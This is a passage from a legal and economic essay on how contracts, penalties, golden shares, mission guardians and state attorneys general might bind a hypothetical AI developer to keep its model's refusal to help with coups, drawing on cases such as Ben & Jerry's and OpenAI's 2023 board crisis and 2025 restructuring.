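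A price also has some advantages over a veto. Larch's finance staff, auditors and investors would see the figure, and a director who wanted to drop the refusal would have to explain to them why doing so was worth the money. If the founders had drafted the Coup Test badly, a later board could pay to escape the mistake.

### How large the sum must be

Suppose that removing the refusal would be worth $4 billion to Larch, perhaps because a government will buy only a model without it. If Larch has a 50% chance of having to pay, the promised sum must exceed $8 billion for removal to lose it money on average. In general, the sum must exceed the gain from removal divided by the chance of payment.

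A one-in-two chance that Larch has to pay may be too high an estimate. The institute has to discover the breach, win in court and collect the money. If the chances of those steps succeeding are 80%, 70% and 90%, the combined chance is about 50%. If Larch hides the altered model well enough to cut the chance of discovery to 16%, the combined chance falls to about 10% and the promised sum must be about $40 billion. Delay also weakens the threat. If Larch would pay five years after taking its profit, and discounts future money at 10% a year, the $8 billion must rise to about $12.9 billion.

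Larch also cannot lose more than it has, so if the whole company is worth $5 billion, a promise to pay $8 billion deters no better than a promise to pay $5 billion. If Larch went bankrupt, the institute would have to compete with other creditors. The institute might also agree to waive its claim in return for much less than the full sum.

The calculation holds only if whoever makes the decision wants money and expects the courts to keep working. A chief executive who is helping to plan a coup wants power, and would have little reason to fear a charity's lawsuit if the coup succeeded. The payment is better suited to deterring a board that is under commercial pressure to remove safeguards.

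### Ways to put the money at risk

The simplest form of this promise is liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the contract that Larch must pay if it breaches. Larch keeps the money until the institute wins in court, possibly years later. With escrow, Larch deposits the money in advance, and an escrow agent pays the institute when the Tester certifies that a failed model is in use. Larch would then have to sue to get the money back. But escrow is expensive. If Larch deposits $8 billion that could earn 10% elsewhere, and the escrow account pays 4%, the arrangement costs Larch $480 million a year.

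A cheaper option is a bond, in which a bank or insurer promises to pay if Larch breaks its word. At a fee of 1%, the bond would cost Larch $80 million a year. But the issuer would expect Larch to reimburse it for any payout and would probably want security, so Larch could still have to tie up much of the money.

Larch could instead promise equity, by giving the institute a right to new shares that takes effect only if Larch breaches the agreement. If Larch is worth $200 billion, a 4% stake would be worth as much as $8 billion in cash. Existing stockholders would bear the cost, including any who had pressed for the change.

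The promise could also go into contracts that Larch needs for other reasons. A loan agreement could treat removal of the refusal as a default, letting the lender demand early repayment. Banks already make sustainability-linked loans, in which the interest rate rises slightly if the borrower misses an environmental target. Customer contracts could let customers cancel and recover their fees if Larch removes the refusal. But large customers may want safeguards removed. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War were in a standoff over contract terms for the military's use of Anthropic's models, according to the law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026).

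For years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a different kind of forfeiture clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause appeared to end in April 2026, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for a binding payment by AI developers concerned profits, not safeguards. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested that developers promise early on to give away part of any extremely large profits they might one day earn. They published a longer report in 2020. A developer would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), 1% of profits from there to 1% of gross world product, 20% of profits from there to 10%, and half of anything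 higher. A company that earned $5 trillion in a $268 trillion world economy would owe about $488 billion.

Such a company would owe a huge amount, but few companies will ever be one. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of such profits by 2060 and estimated the expected cost at signing to be about $649 million. They argued that American company law therefore permits the clause, because courts judge a corporate gift by what the board could expect when it approved it. Larch's founding board could reason similarly. If it sees a 1% chance that Larch will ever remove the refusal, and a 50% chance of paying if it does, an $8 billion promise has an expected cost of $40 million.

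Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modeled a race between developers and found that in a wide range of scenarios they would gain from joining a windfall clause, and that they would join more often when the race was more dangerous. But developers must also believe that the commitments are credible. A law student's post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, argues that a developer about to earn a windfall would usually find it cheaper to break the contract, which lawyers call efficient breach. Keeping the contract would mean handing over, say, 10% of the windfall for certain, while breaking it would carry only some chance of paying that much plus legal fees.

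No major developer appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI came closest by capping its investors' returns from 2019 and leaving anything above the cap to its nonprofit, but it dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025. The nonprofit instead received stock, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Neither arrangement made the nonprofit's share depend on what OpenAI's models refuse to do.

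### Why an American court may refuse the sum

American courts enforce liquidated damages but not penalties. Section 356 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, requires the sum to be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. According to Qualls (2016), the test in almost every state requires that the harm be hard to estimate and that the sum be a reasonable estimate of it.

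Larch's promise easily passes the first part of the test, since nobody can predict how much harm a model that helps with coups will cause, but it probably fails the second. The founders calculated the $8 billion from Larch's gain and its chance of escaping payment, whereas the court will look at the loss to the party that received the promise, here the institute. If Larch breaks its word, the institute would perhaps lose only some money it spent on testing. The people who would suffer from a coup are not parties to the contract, so they ordinarily could not sue on it.

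If a court finds that the clause is a penalty, it strikes out the whole sum, and the institute must prove its actual loss, which might be close to zero. Asking for too much is therefore risky. If a court has an 80% chance of upholding $500 million and a 5% chance of upholding $8 billion, either clause would cost Larch an average of $400 million, a tenth of what it stands to gain, even if the institute is certain to discover the breach and collect any sum the court upholds.

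Calling the arrangement a bond doesn't help, because section 356 also caps a penalty in a bond at the amount of the loss. *A theory of efficient penalty* argues for abolishing these special rules and notes that parties may want such a clause as an extra inducement to perform. Larch's founders want it for that purpose, which American courts distrust.

Developers could do better by making the promise to parties that would actually lose money if the safeguards were removed. Businesses that had built products on Larch's model might have to switch suppliers if it became notorious for helping with coups. If 1,000 of them each had a contract setting damages at $2 million, as a reasonable estimate of the loss, Larch would risk owing $2 billion. But a customer that welcomed the removal would have no reason to claim, and some customers might not have lost anything.

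### More permissive rules in England and Germany

In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court changed the test that English judges apply. According to the judgment, published by the National Archives, a sum payable on breach is a penalty only if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the promisee in having the contract performed. The court decided two appeals together and upheld the disputed term in each. In one, a businessman who had sold a controlling stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group would lose part of the price if he competed with it. In the other, a parking company called ParkingEye had charged a motorist £85 for overstaying two free hours.

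The parking case is more useful to Larch's institute. ParkingEye lost nothing when the motorist overstayed, and its charge was mainly a deterrent. The judges accepted the charge because the company had an interest in managing the spaces for the shops, their customers and the public. A charity devoted to preventing coups could make a similar argument. The court's strong presumption that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power can judge what is legitimate would also help it. But the judges added that ParkingEye could not charge whatever it liked, and the payment here would be $8 billion, compared with £85 in that case. According to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a skeptical English court would probably find a payment of billions extravagant, particularly if the promisee had given little in return.

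Larch's lawyers might try to avoid the rule, since in England it covers only payments for breach. If Larch agrees to pay for removing the refusal but never promises to keep it, the payment is a price and cannot be a penalty. This may not work, because judges look at the substance of a contract as well as its wording. It would also leave the institute unable to ask a court to stop the removal, since Larch would be breaking no promise.

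The *Cavendish* judgment also approved an earlier decision allowing a lender to charge more interest after a default, because a borrower in default is a greater credit risk. That reasoning applies better to a missed payment than to retraining a model, so a loan that charged Larch a higher rate for retraining would need a different justification.

Continental law takes a different approach, which *Penalty Clauses* (Baum, 2012) traces to Rome. Roman courts could award only money, so they could not directly enforce a promise whose performance had no monetary value to the recipient. The institute has much the same problem. Romans got around it by attaching a fixed payment to the promise.

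Under the German Civil Code's title *Earnest, contractual penalty*, a court may reduce a disproportionate penalty, but *§ 348* of the Handelsgesetzbuch, the commercial code, removes that power when a merchant promised the penalty in the course of business. The general duty of good faith can still limit such a penalty. The Bundesgerichtshof (2008), Germany's highest civil court, relied on that duty when it let a penalty claim against companies that had sold children's heating cushions continue only up to €200,000. Rieble (2009), in *"Kinderwärmekissen" und Vertragsstrafendogmatik*, objects that the court departed from the statute and invented a special right to reductions.

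Larch and the institute could choose German law for their contract. An American court might disregard the choice if neither had a real connection with Germany, so keeping the money there as well would be safer.

### Losing a benefit instead of paying a penalty

Delaware's judges have been much more willing to enforce contracts that make someone give up a conditional benefit. In *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), six partners had left a financial firm and, according to the firm, started competing with it within a year. Their partnership agreement let the firm withhold deferred payments from anyone who competed during the four years after leaving, and each stood to lose between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million. A lower court found the restriction unreasonable, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. The justices reasoned that liquidated damages are a remedy for breach,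 whereas not competing was a condition of being owed the money. They also relied on the state's partnership statute, which permits penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary contract could not contain. Delaware's statute on limited liability companies (LLCs) has a matching provision.

Later that year, in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024), the same court extended this reasoning beyond partnerships. LKQ wanted a former plant manager, whose salary had been $109,000, to repay the proceeds of stock he had sold. The justices left open whether they would review a repayment term so extreme that an unsophisticated employee had no real choice.

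Neither ruling would make a plain promise to pay $8 billion enforceable, because that is still a payment for breach. The rulings might help if Larch were instead the party waiting to be paid. Larch could transfer $8 billion outright to an LLC that the institute controls. Under its agreement, the LLC would pay Larch the income each year that Larch's models passed the Coup Test, return the fund after a fixed period, and give everything to charity if Larch released a model that failed. A judge might still treat the fund as Larch's own deposit. *Cantor Fitzgerald* also involved people who gave up a benefit for well-paid work elsewhere, which differs considerably from a company forfeiting billions for the public's sake.

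The rulings fit Larch's executives better. Suppose the chief executive owns 2% of the company, so that a $4 billion gain for Larch is worth $80 million to them. If they had a one-in-two chance of forfeiting conditional stock, a little over $160 million of it would outweigh that gain. That is a fiftieth of the sum needed to deter the company. The forfeited stock should go to the institute, and the institute should be a party to the agreement, because Larch would otherwise have to enforce it against its own chief executive. Directors are a harder case, because a stockholder could complain that the forfeiture gave them a personal reason to neglect their duties to the company.

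An executive who forfeited the stock might argue that the rest of the agreement had lapsed too. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in February 2026, as Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract*. The court based its decision on what the employee had received when signing. A promise not to take the weights to another company could therefore still bind an executive who had forfeited the stock that Larch gave for it.

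### Asking a court to order performance

The institute may prefer a court order to money. It could ask for specific performance, which is an order to do what the contract requires, or an injunction forbidding a breach. American and English courts usually grant these only when money would be an inadequate remedy. The institute's lack of financial loss would probably defeat its claim to $8 billion, but it helps here because no payment would give the institute what Larch had promised.

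Before ordering a party to perform a contract, Delaware's Court of Chancery requires clear proof that the contract is valid and its terms are definite. It also considers whether the promisee has done its part and whether the order would cause more hardship than it prevents. It often gives weight to a clause in which both sides agree that money would be inadequate. When Elon Musk tried to abandon his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022, the contract included a $1 billion termination fee. Technology shares were falling, so paying that amount might have been cheaper for him than completing the purchase. Twitter sued to make him complete it, and he did so before the trial.

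Judges are more willing to forbid a specific act than to supervise a business. In 1997 Britain's House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to stay open, although its lease required it to, partly because the courts might have had to keep checking how the store was run. Larch's contract should therefore forbid the use of a failed model, because a judge can check for a breach against the Tester's certificate. A duty to "maintain safeguards" would raise the same objection as the supermarket's duty to stay open.

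*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* describes two further obstacles in English law. A court won't order a developer to keep a promise if the other party gave nothing in return, so the institute should provide something real, such as paying for the tests. A court also won't make a developer break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith, so Larch might block an order by licensing the altered model to an innocent customer before the institute reached a judge. The post suggests promising shares instead of cash, because English courts treat some shares as unique and may be more willing to order their transfer.

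A court can issue a temporary order within days, but the institute has to know about Larch's plans in time to ask for one. The contract should therefore require Larch to give notice, perhaps ten business days, before it puts any untested or failed model into use. American courts can order performance even when a contract also sets damages, so the institute can have both remedies. However, it can't get an order for performance if the contract lets Larch choose freely between keeping the refusal and paying, and that wording is the most likely to protect the payment from the penalty rule.

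## The case that mission guardians fail or do harm

Trusts, golden shares and key custodians all give outsiders some power over a company, and the outsiders may use it badly. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) makes the fullest argument that they will. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors for the sake of a mission. By their count, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have ever combined such guardians with outside investors and a mission that sharply conflicts with profit. Fried and Reiter think the arrangement has already failed at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI.

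### Why guardians might do harm

An ordinary company can pay its directors to raise profits, and its investors can replace directors who don't. Neither method works on mission guardians. Nobody can measure how much good guardians have done for humanity, so a company can't reward them for it, and nobody outside their own group can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals".

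Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because the company needs money and its founders and staff want it to grow. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. If guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement has arguably worked as intended. It has clearly failed if they harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

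They also doubt that restraint by only one or two developers would help the public much. Anthropic had the same doubt when it dropped its promise to pause.

On this view, Anthropic was prudent to let a large majority of stockholders remove its trust. Trustees who fear removal will avoid provoking investors, though Fried and Reiter admit that the same fear makes trustees less useful to the public. Their paper came out before Anthropic's listing. Since the listing, the founders and employees seem to hold the power to remove the trust. If so, that power no longer protects outside investors in the way Fried and Reiter had in mind.

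### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it with a strong interest in progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. Unilever, a much larger consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to leave part of Ben & Jerry's business to an independent board.

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the other nine went to "Class I" directors, who chose their own colleagues and successors. Only a majority of the Class I directors could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. It also controlled charitable giving and could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways the board reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity". Unilever appointed the chief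 executive and controlled finance, operations and everything else.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board later told a court that it had objected in 2008 to closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever had kept the plant open.

The public fight was over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream there since the late 1980s, under a license that also covered Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2021, with Anuradha Mittal as board chair, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop sales in the occupied territory and would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbade companies that sold in Israel to refuse to sell in the settlements, so the board could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had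 appointed, added a line to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned that line.

At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger and some of Unilever's investors sued. Around the time of the announcement, Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott, because Unilever also published disappointing results that week. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then he had also failed in a very large takeover bid and had an activist investor on his board. The guardians probably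 cost Unilever a lot of money, but nobody has shown how much.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him full ownership of the Israeli business, including in the settlements, with the right to sell under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. Until then he had held only a license, which was about to expire. This outcome is the main evidence that the guardians defeated their own mission.

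### What the courts decided about Ben & Jerry's

Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 on July 1, 2022 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees against. The board asked a federal court in New York to block the transfer, but the deal had already closed. In August the judge refused a preliminary injunction because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, even though the 2000 merger agreement stated that a breach would cause such harm and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. Larch's founders could put a similar clause in their contract, but they shouldn't rely on it, which is another reason to require advance notice.

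The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also promised to support Palestinian almond growers, and in 2023 it agreed to spend $2 million a year on this for at least ten years. Mittal then picked two groups that support boycotting Israel, and Unilever refused its consent. An arbitrator found the refusal reasonable in March 2024.

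The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and blocking statements about Gaza. It later accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Trump and ousting a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned.

By then Unilever had announced that it would move its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. It completed the separation in December 2025. Magnum, now Ben & Jerry's parent, could not dismiss the Class I directors, so it changed the rules on who could serve. A new nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, ended the terms of Mittal and two others. The remaining Class I directors left rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the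 board's eight members had gone by January 2026. The two who stayed had links to Magnum or Unilever.

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement gave neither the Class I directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company funds, a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still sue on their own behalf over the missed payments, and they can challenge the new eligibility rules. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

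The judge accepted that the board's authority was "in tension" with its limited power to sue (Inklebarger 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The founders had negotiated real responsibilities for the board but had not given it adequate power to enforce Unilever's promises. As a result, the court may never rule on most of the promises that Unilever is accused of breaking.

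Ben & Jerry's has independent directors again, having added three in August 2026 (Mirza (2026), *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Magnum had earlier said that it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the other directors, so the new directors owe their seats to the company they are supposed to resist. In July the Ben & Jerry's Foundation warned that funding cuts had put its operations at risk, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey (2026), *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Cohen, a co-founder of Ben & Jerry's, says Magnum is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticizing Trump, while Magnum says the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times (2026), *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*). Cohen was still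 campaigning against Magnum on December 1 (Brady (2026), *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

Fried and Reiter present these events as a failure of guardians who had too much power. (Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.) But they could also show that the guardians had too little power. Unilever gave away the Israeli business over their objection, a judge would not stop it, and a change to the bylaws removed them. Their attempt to leave Israel did backfire, since they lost any later chance to end the license. But they also won money for the almond growers that the growers would not otherwise have had.

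### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had much broader legal power than Ben & Jerry's directors did. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the OpenAI company that raised money and employed the staff, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. Investors had received a written warning that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and that the mission came before profit.

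1. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest.
2. Over the weekend, investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission.
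3. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there.
4. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. One of the signatories was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to remove Altman three days earlier.
5. On November 22 the board agreed to take Altman back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left.

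The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and no court ever had to rule on it, but they lacked almost everything else the company needed. The employees had the skills, and most were ready to leave. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion, much of it reportedly as computing credit, and Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut it off. The employees also had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, because investors were backing out of a plan to buy their shares. That sale went ahead after he returned, at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

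During the crisis, one director told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. That might have been true if destroying it had ended its research, but the staff would have continued the work at Microsoft, under the same chief executive and with no nonprofit overseeing them.

Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble too. The directors' concerns about Altman were at least partly about safety, yet he stayed, most of them left, and researchers who cared about safety, including Sutskever, later founded competing companies. The evidence that the board set back its own mission is weaker here than at Ben & Jerry's. Altman would have stayed if the board had done nothing, and the researchers left months later, perhaps for other reasons. The directors may have lost partly because of bad tactics, since they never gave the staff a detailed explanation.

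### Who gains power when stockholders lose it

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the same five days differently. OpenAI had protected its board from stockholders, who posed little threat, but not from the employees and suppliers whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders".

Employees often discourage a company from taking risks, because they lose their jobs if it fails. At OpenAI, however, they stood to become rich if the company succeeded and could easily find other work if it didn't. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. Anthropic has similar relationships with Google and Amazon, and pays its staff partly in stock. If Anthropic's employees can now also help overrule the trustees, the people the chapter describes as most dangerous to the mission have a formal vote as well as the power to quit.

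The chapter considers two ways to reduce the problem. A developer could make employees' shares depend on safety goals and have an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge the results. But such shares typically pay out after about three years, and some harms would take longer to appear. A developer could also pay employees more in cash and raise the money with unusual debt, such as a bond it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, or cheap debt that turns into stock if the developer abandons its mission. Few investors want to lend on those terms, and AI developers need enormous sums.

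Mission guardians are too weak in the chapter's account and too strong in Fried and Reiter's, but both can be true of the same board. OpenAI's directors had one drastic power, and using it nearly destroyed the company. They still lost to the people who controlled its labor and computers.

### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they could not show it from so few companies. Even if the three cases were a random sample, which they are not, two failures would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for the true failure rate. OpenAI had guardians because it began as a nonprofit, and it could not easily get rid of them when it needed investors. Anthropic's guardians have not faced a serious test.

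Ben & Jerry's guardians also lasted two decades without open conflict. Fried told Gioino that an arrangement "has to work for the long term", under successors nobody can foresee. That standard suits an ice cream brand, but Larch's founders might accept an arrangement that is likely to fail after 20 years if it protects the refusal for the next five.

### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark and Germany

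A much larger group of companies has had self-appointed controllers for generations. Foundations control the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The German engineering company Bosch separates money from control, as Anthropic does. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch's equity, while a trust has 93% of the votes.

Most studies have found that foundation-owned companies do no worse than others, which is evidence against the view that unaccountable controllers generally run companies badly. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did at least as well as other companies listed there. Herrmann and Franke (2002) reached a similar result for Germany. Danish data compiled by Steen Thomsen and colleagues suggest that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40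 years, compared with about 10% of others. Some of that gap must come from selection, since founders rarely create a foundation to own a business that is about to fail.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen examined more than 100 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. They found better financial results where the foundation kept more distance from the company's managers, for instance by having fewer people sit on both boards. Distance may help a foundation's directors judge managers as an owner would. Anthropic's trustees have this distance because they do not sit on its board. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that trustees with one-year terms will come to think like owners.

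Investors evidently thought the Hershey chocolate company would be worth more without the charitable trust that controls it. When the trust announced in 2002 that it would sell its stake, Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30, though part of the rise was presumably the premium that a buyer would pay for control. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, the trustees abandoned it, and the price fell to $65. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) compared these movements with the wider market and estimated that blocking the sale had cost stockholders about $2.7 billion.

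Fried and Reiter have a good answer to the European evidence. The Hershey trust needs profits to run a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs them to pay for medical research. Both want roughly what other stockholders want, so they rarely have to choose between their missions and the company's profits. Bosch's controllers have no outside investors to disappoint. The studies, which measured profit, risk and survival, therefore show that people without a personal stake can oversee a successful business for a long time. None of them tested whether a foundation would keep an expensive safeguard while competitors dropped theirs.

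### A broad mission compared with a narrow veto

Ben & Jerry's directors had a vague mission to "meet human needs and eliminate injustices", and its objectives could evolve if they stayed consistent with the company's history. Fried and Reiter argue that a boycott of Israel was never part of that history, and that the articles required the mission to be nonpartisan. The directors thought the boycott plainly fell within their duties. The contract made matters worse by giving them responsibility for the brand and Unilever responsibility for operations, because a license to make ice cream in Israel concerns both.

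The golden share proposed for Larch would leave much less to argue about because it is tied to the Coup Test. A Holder could not use it to act on strong opinions about the Middle East or Larch's chief executive. The board's reported stand over the Waterbury plant was similarly limited to one specific act, and it ended without a lawsuit.

The Holder could still misuse a narrow power. It might withhold its consent to correcting a faulty test until Larch gave money to a cause the Holder liked, much as Fried and Reiter say Ben & Jerry's directors used their position to get money for groups they favored. Larch's founders could forbid the Holder to take anything in return for its consent and let a court or an arbitrator overrule a refusal made in bad faith.

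A narrow veto would probably also provoke less of a revolt than OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Altman, because blocking one release delays a product, while the dismissal threatened the value of every employee's shares over a weekend. But if the blocked model were worth billions, Larch's engineers could still threaten to leave and build another elsewhere, and the Holder could not legally make them stay.

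## The case that only a public enforcer can hold a developer to its promise

Private parties with the right to enforce a promise often stop enforcing it. Land trusts leave violations unchallenged because they can't afford to sue, and Ben & Jerry's directors settled with Unilever once and lost their seats during their second lawsuit. The institute that holds Larch's golden share might also tire of a dispute, come to depend on Larch's donations, or accept a settlement that lets Larch remove the refusal.

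A state attorney general is harder to wear down than a private plaintiff. The office has salaried lawyers, can demand documents before it sues, and doesn't have to show that it lost anything itself. It can also continue a case after the person who began it has left. On this view, Larch's promise will bind a later board only if a public officer can enforce it.

### How charity law binds assets to a purpose

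Attorneys general already hold charities to their stated purposes. When somebody gives property to a charity for a stated purpose, the charity's directors generally cannot later decide to use it for something else or share it among themselves. To change the purpose, they usually need a court's permission, which depends on showing that the original purpose has become impossible or impractical. A charity has no stockholders to object if the directors ignore these limits, and the public it serves is too large and scattered to sue, so the attorney general acts for the public.

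Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI. Neither attorney general has this role at Anthropic's trust, which is not a charity.

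Larch is a business, so charity law would not cover its promises directly. But the founders could make the institute a charity and give it the golden share, or the weights themselves, for the stated purpose of preserving the refusal. If the institute's directors then sold their consent for a donation to another cause, the attorney general could sue them for misusing a charitable asset. This would constrain the Holder more than Larch, but it would still be useful because one of the main risks is that the Holder consents when it shouldn't.

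The purpose would have to be narrow. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and its directors could argue in good faith that either keeping or dropping almost any safeguard served it.

### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October after reading about the plan in the news. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged attorneys general to stop the plan, arguing that the nonprofit's control protected the charitable purpose.

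OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in 2025. In September, Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, warned the board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it (MLex, *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025). In late October, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised restructuring that made the business a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. They had leverage that a private holder seldom has, because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it went ahead.

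The table combines Delaware's published conditions with the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General's Office (2025). The Class N stock in the table is OpenAI's and is unrelated to Anthropic's class of the same name.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | How the term can change or end |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of the business | The foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | Lasts while the foundation holds its Class N stock, which its board may choose to give up |
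| Mission | The business has the same mission as the foundation | The foundation must approve any change and first give California 21 days' notice |
| Safety and security decisions | The business's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' returns | A charter provision; California's 21-day notice list does not name it |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | No end date; California gets advance notice of material changes to its authority |
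| Overlap between the boards | At least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the business's board | OpenAI had a year to comply; no end date |
| Headquarters | Both organizations stay in California | Subject to the mission and the directors' duties; 21 days' notice before a move |
| Reporting to California | Senior staff of the business are available to meet officials every quarter, and a foundation committee twice a year | Lasts as long as the memorandum |

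The committee's power to halt a release is the closest thing any leading developer has to the veto proposed for Larch. It is broader in one way, since the committee can act without a failed test, but weaker because the committee may approve anything. None of the terms requires OpenAI's models to refuse any particular request. If the committee agreed to let the models stop refusing to help with coups, OpenAI would not have broken its agreement with either state.

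The attorneys general do not have a veto either. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, a loss of its Class N rights or a move out of the state, and could use that time to object or prepare a lawsuit. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21 days. The foundation must also pay the reasonable costs of experts the attorney general hires to review the change, but not the costs of a lawsuit.

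Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and it gives donors, employees and users no right to sue. California can enforce it in the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction OpenAI accepted in advance. The memorandum has no expiry date, but the two parties can end it by written agreement, so a later attorney general could release OpenAI without anyone else's consent. Delaware attached its terms to a decision not to object, and Attorney General Jennings would presumably enforce them through her general authority over nonprofits.

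No dispute over these terms appears to have reached court. That is only weak evidence that OpenAI has complied, because its regular meetings with California officials are private.

Critics of the restructuring disagree about its value. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did try in November 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman, but their failure tends to support Weissman's point. Under the 2025 terms, all but two of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the company's board, which they are supposed to supervise.

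### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission as a donor

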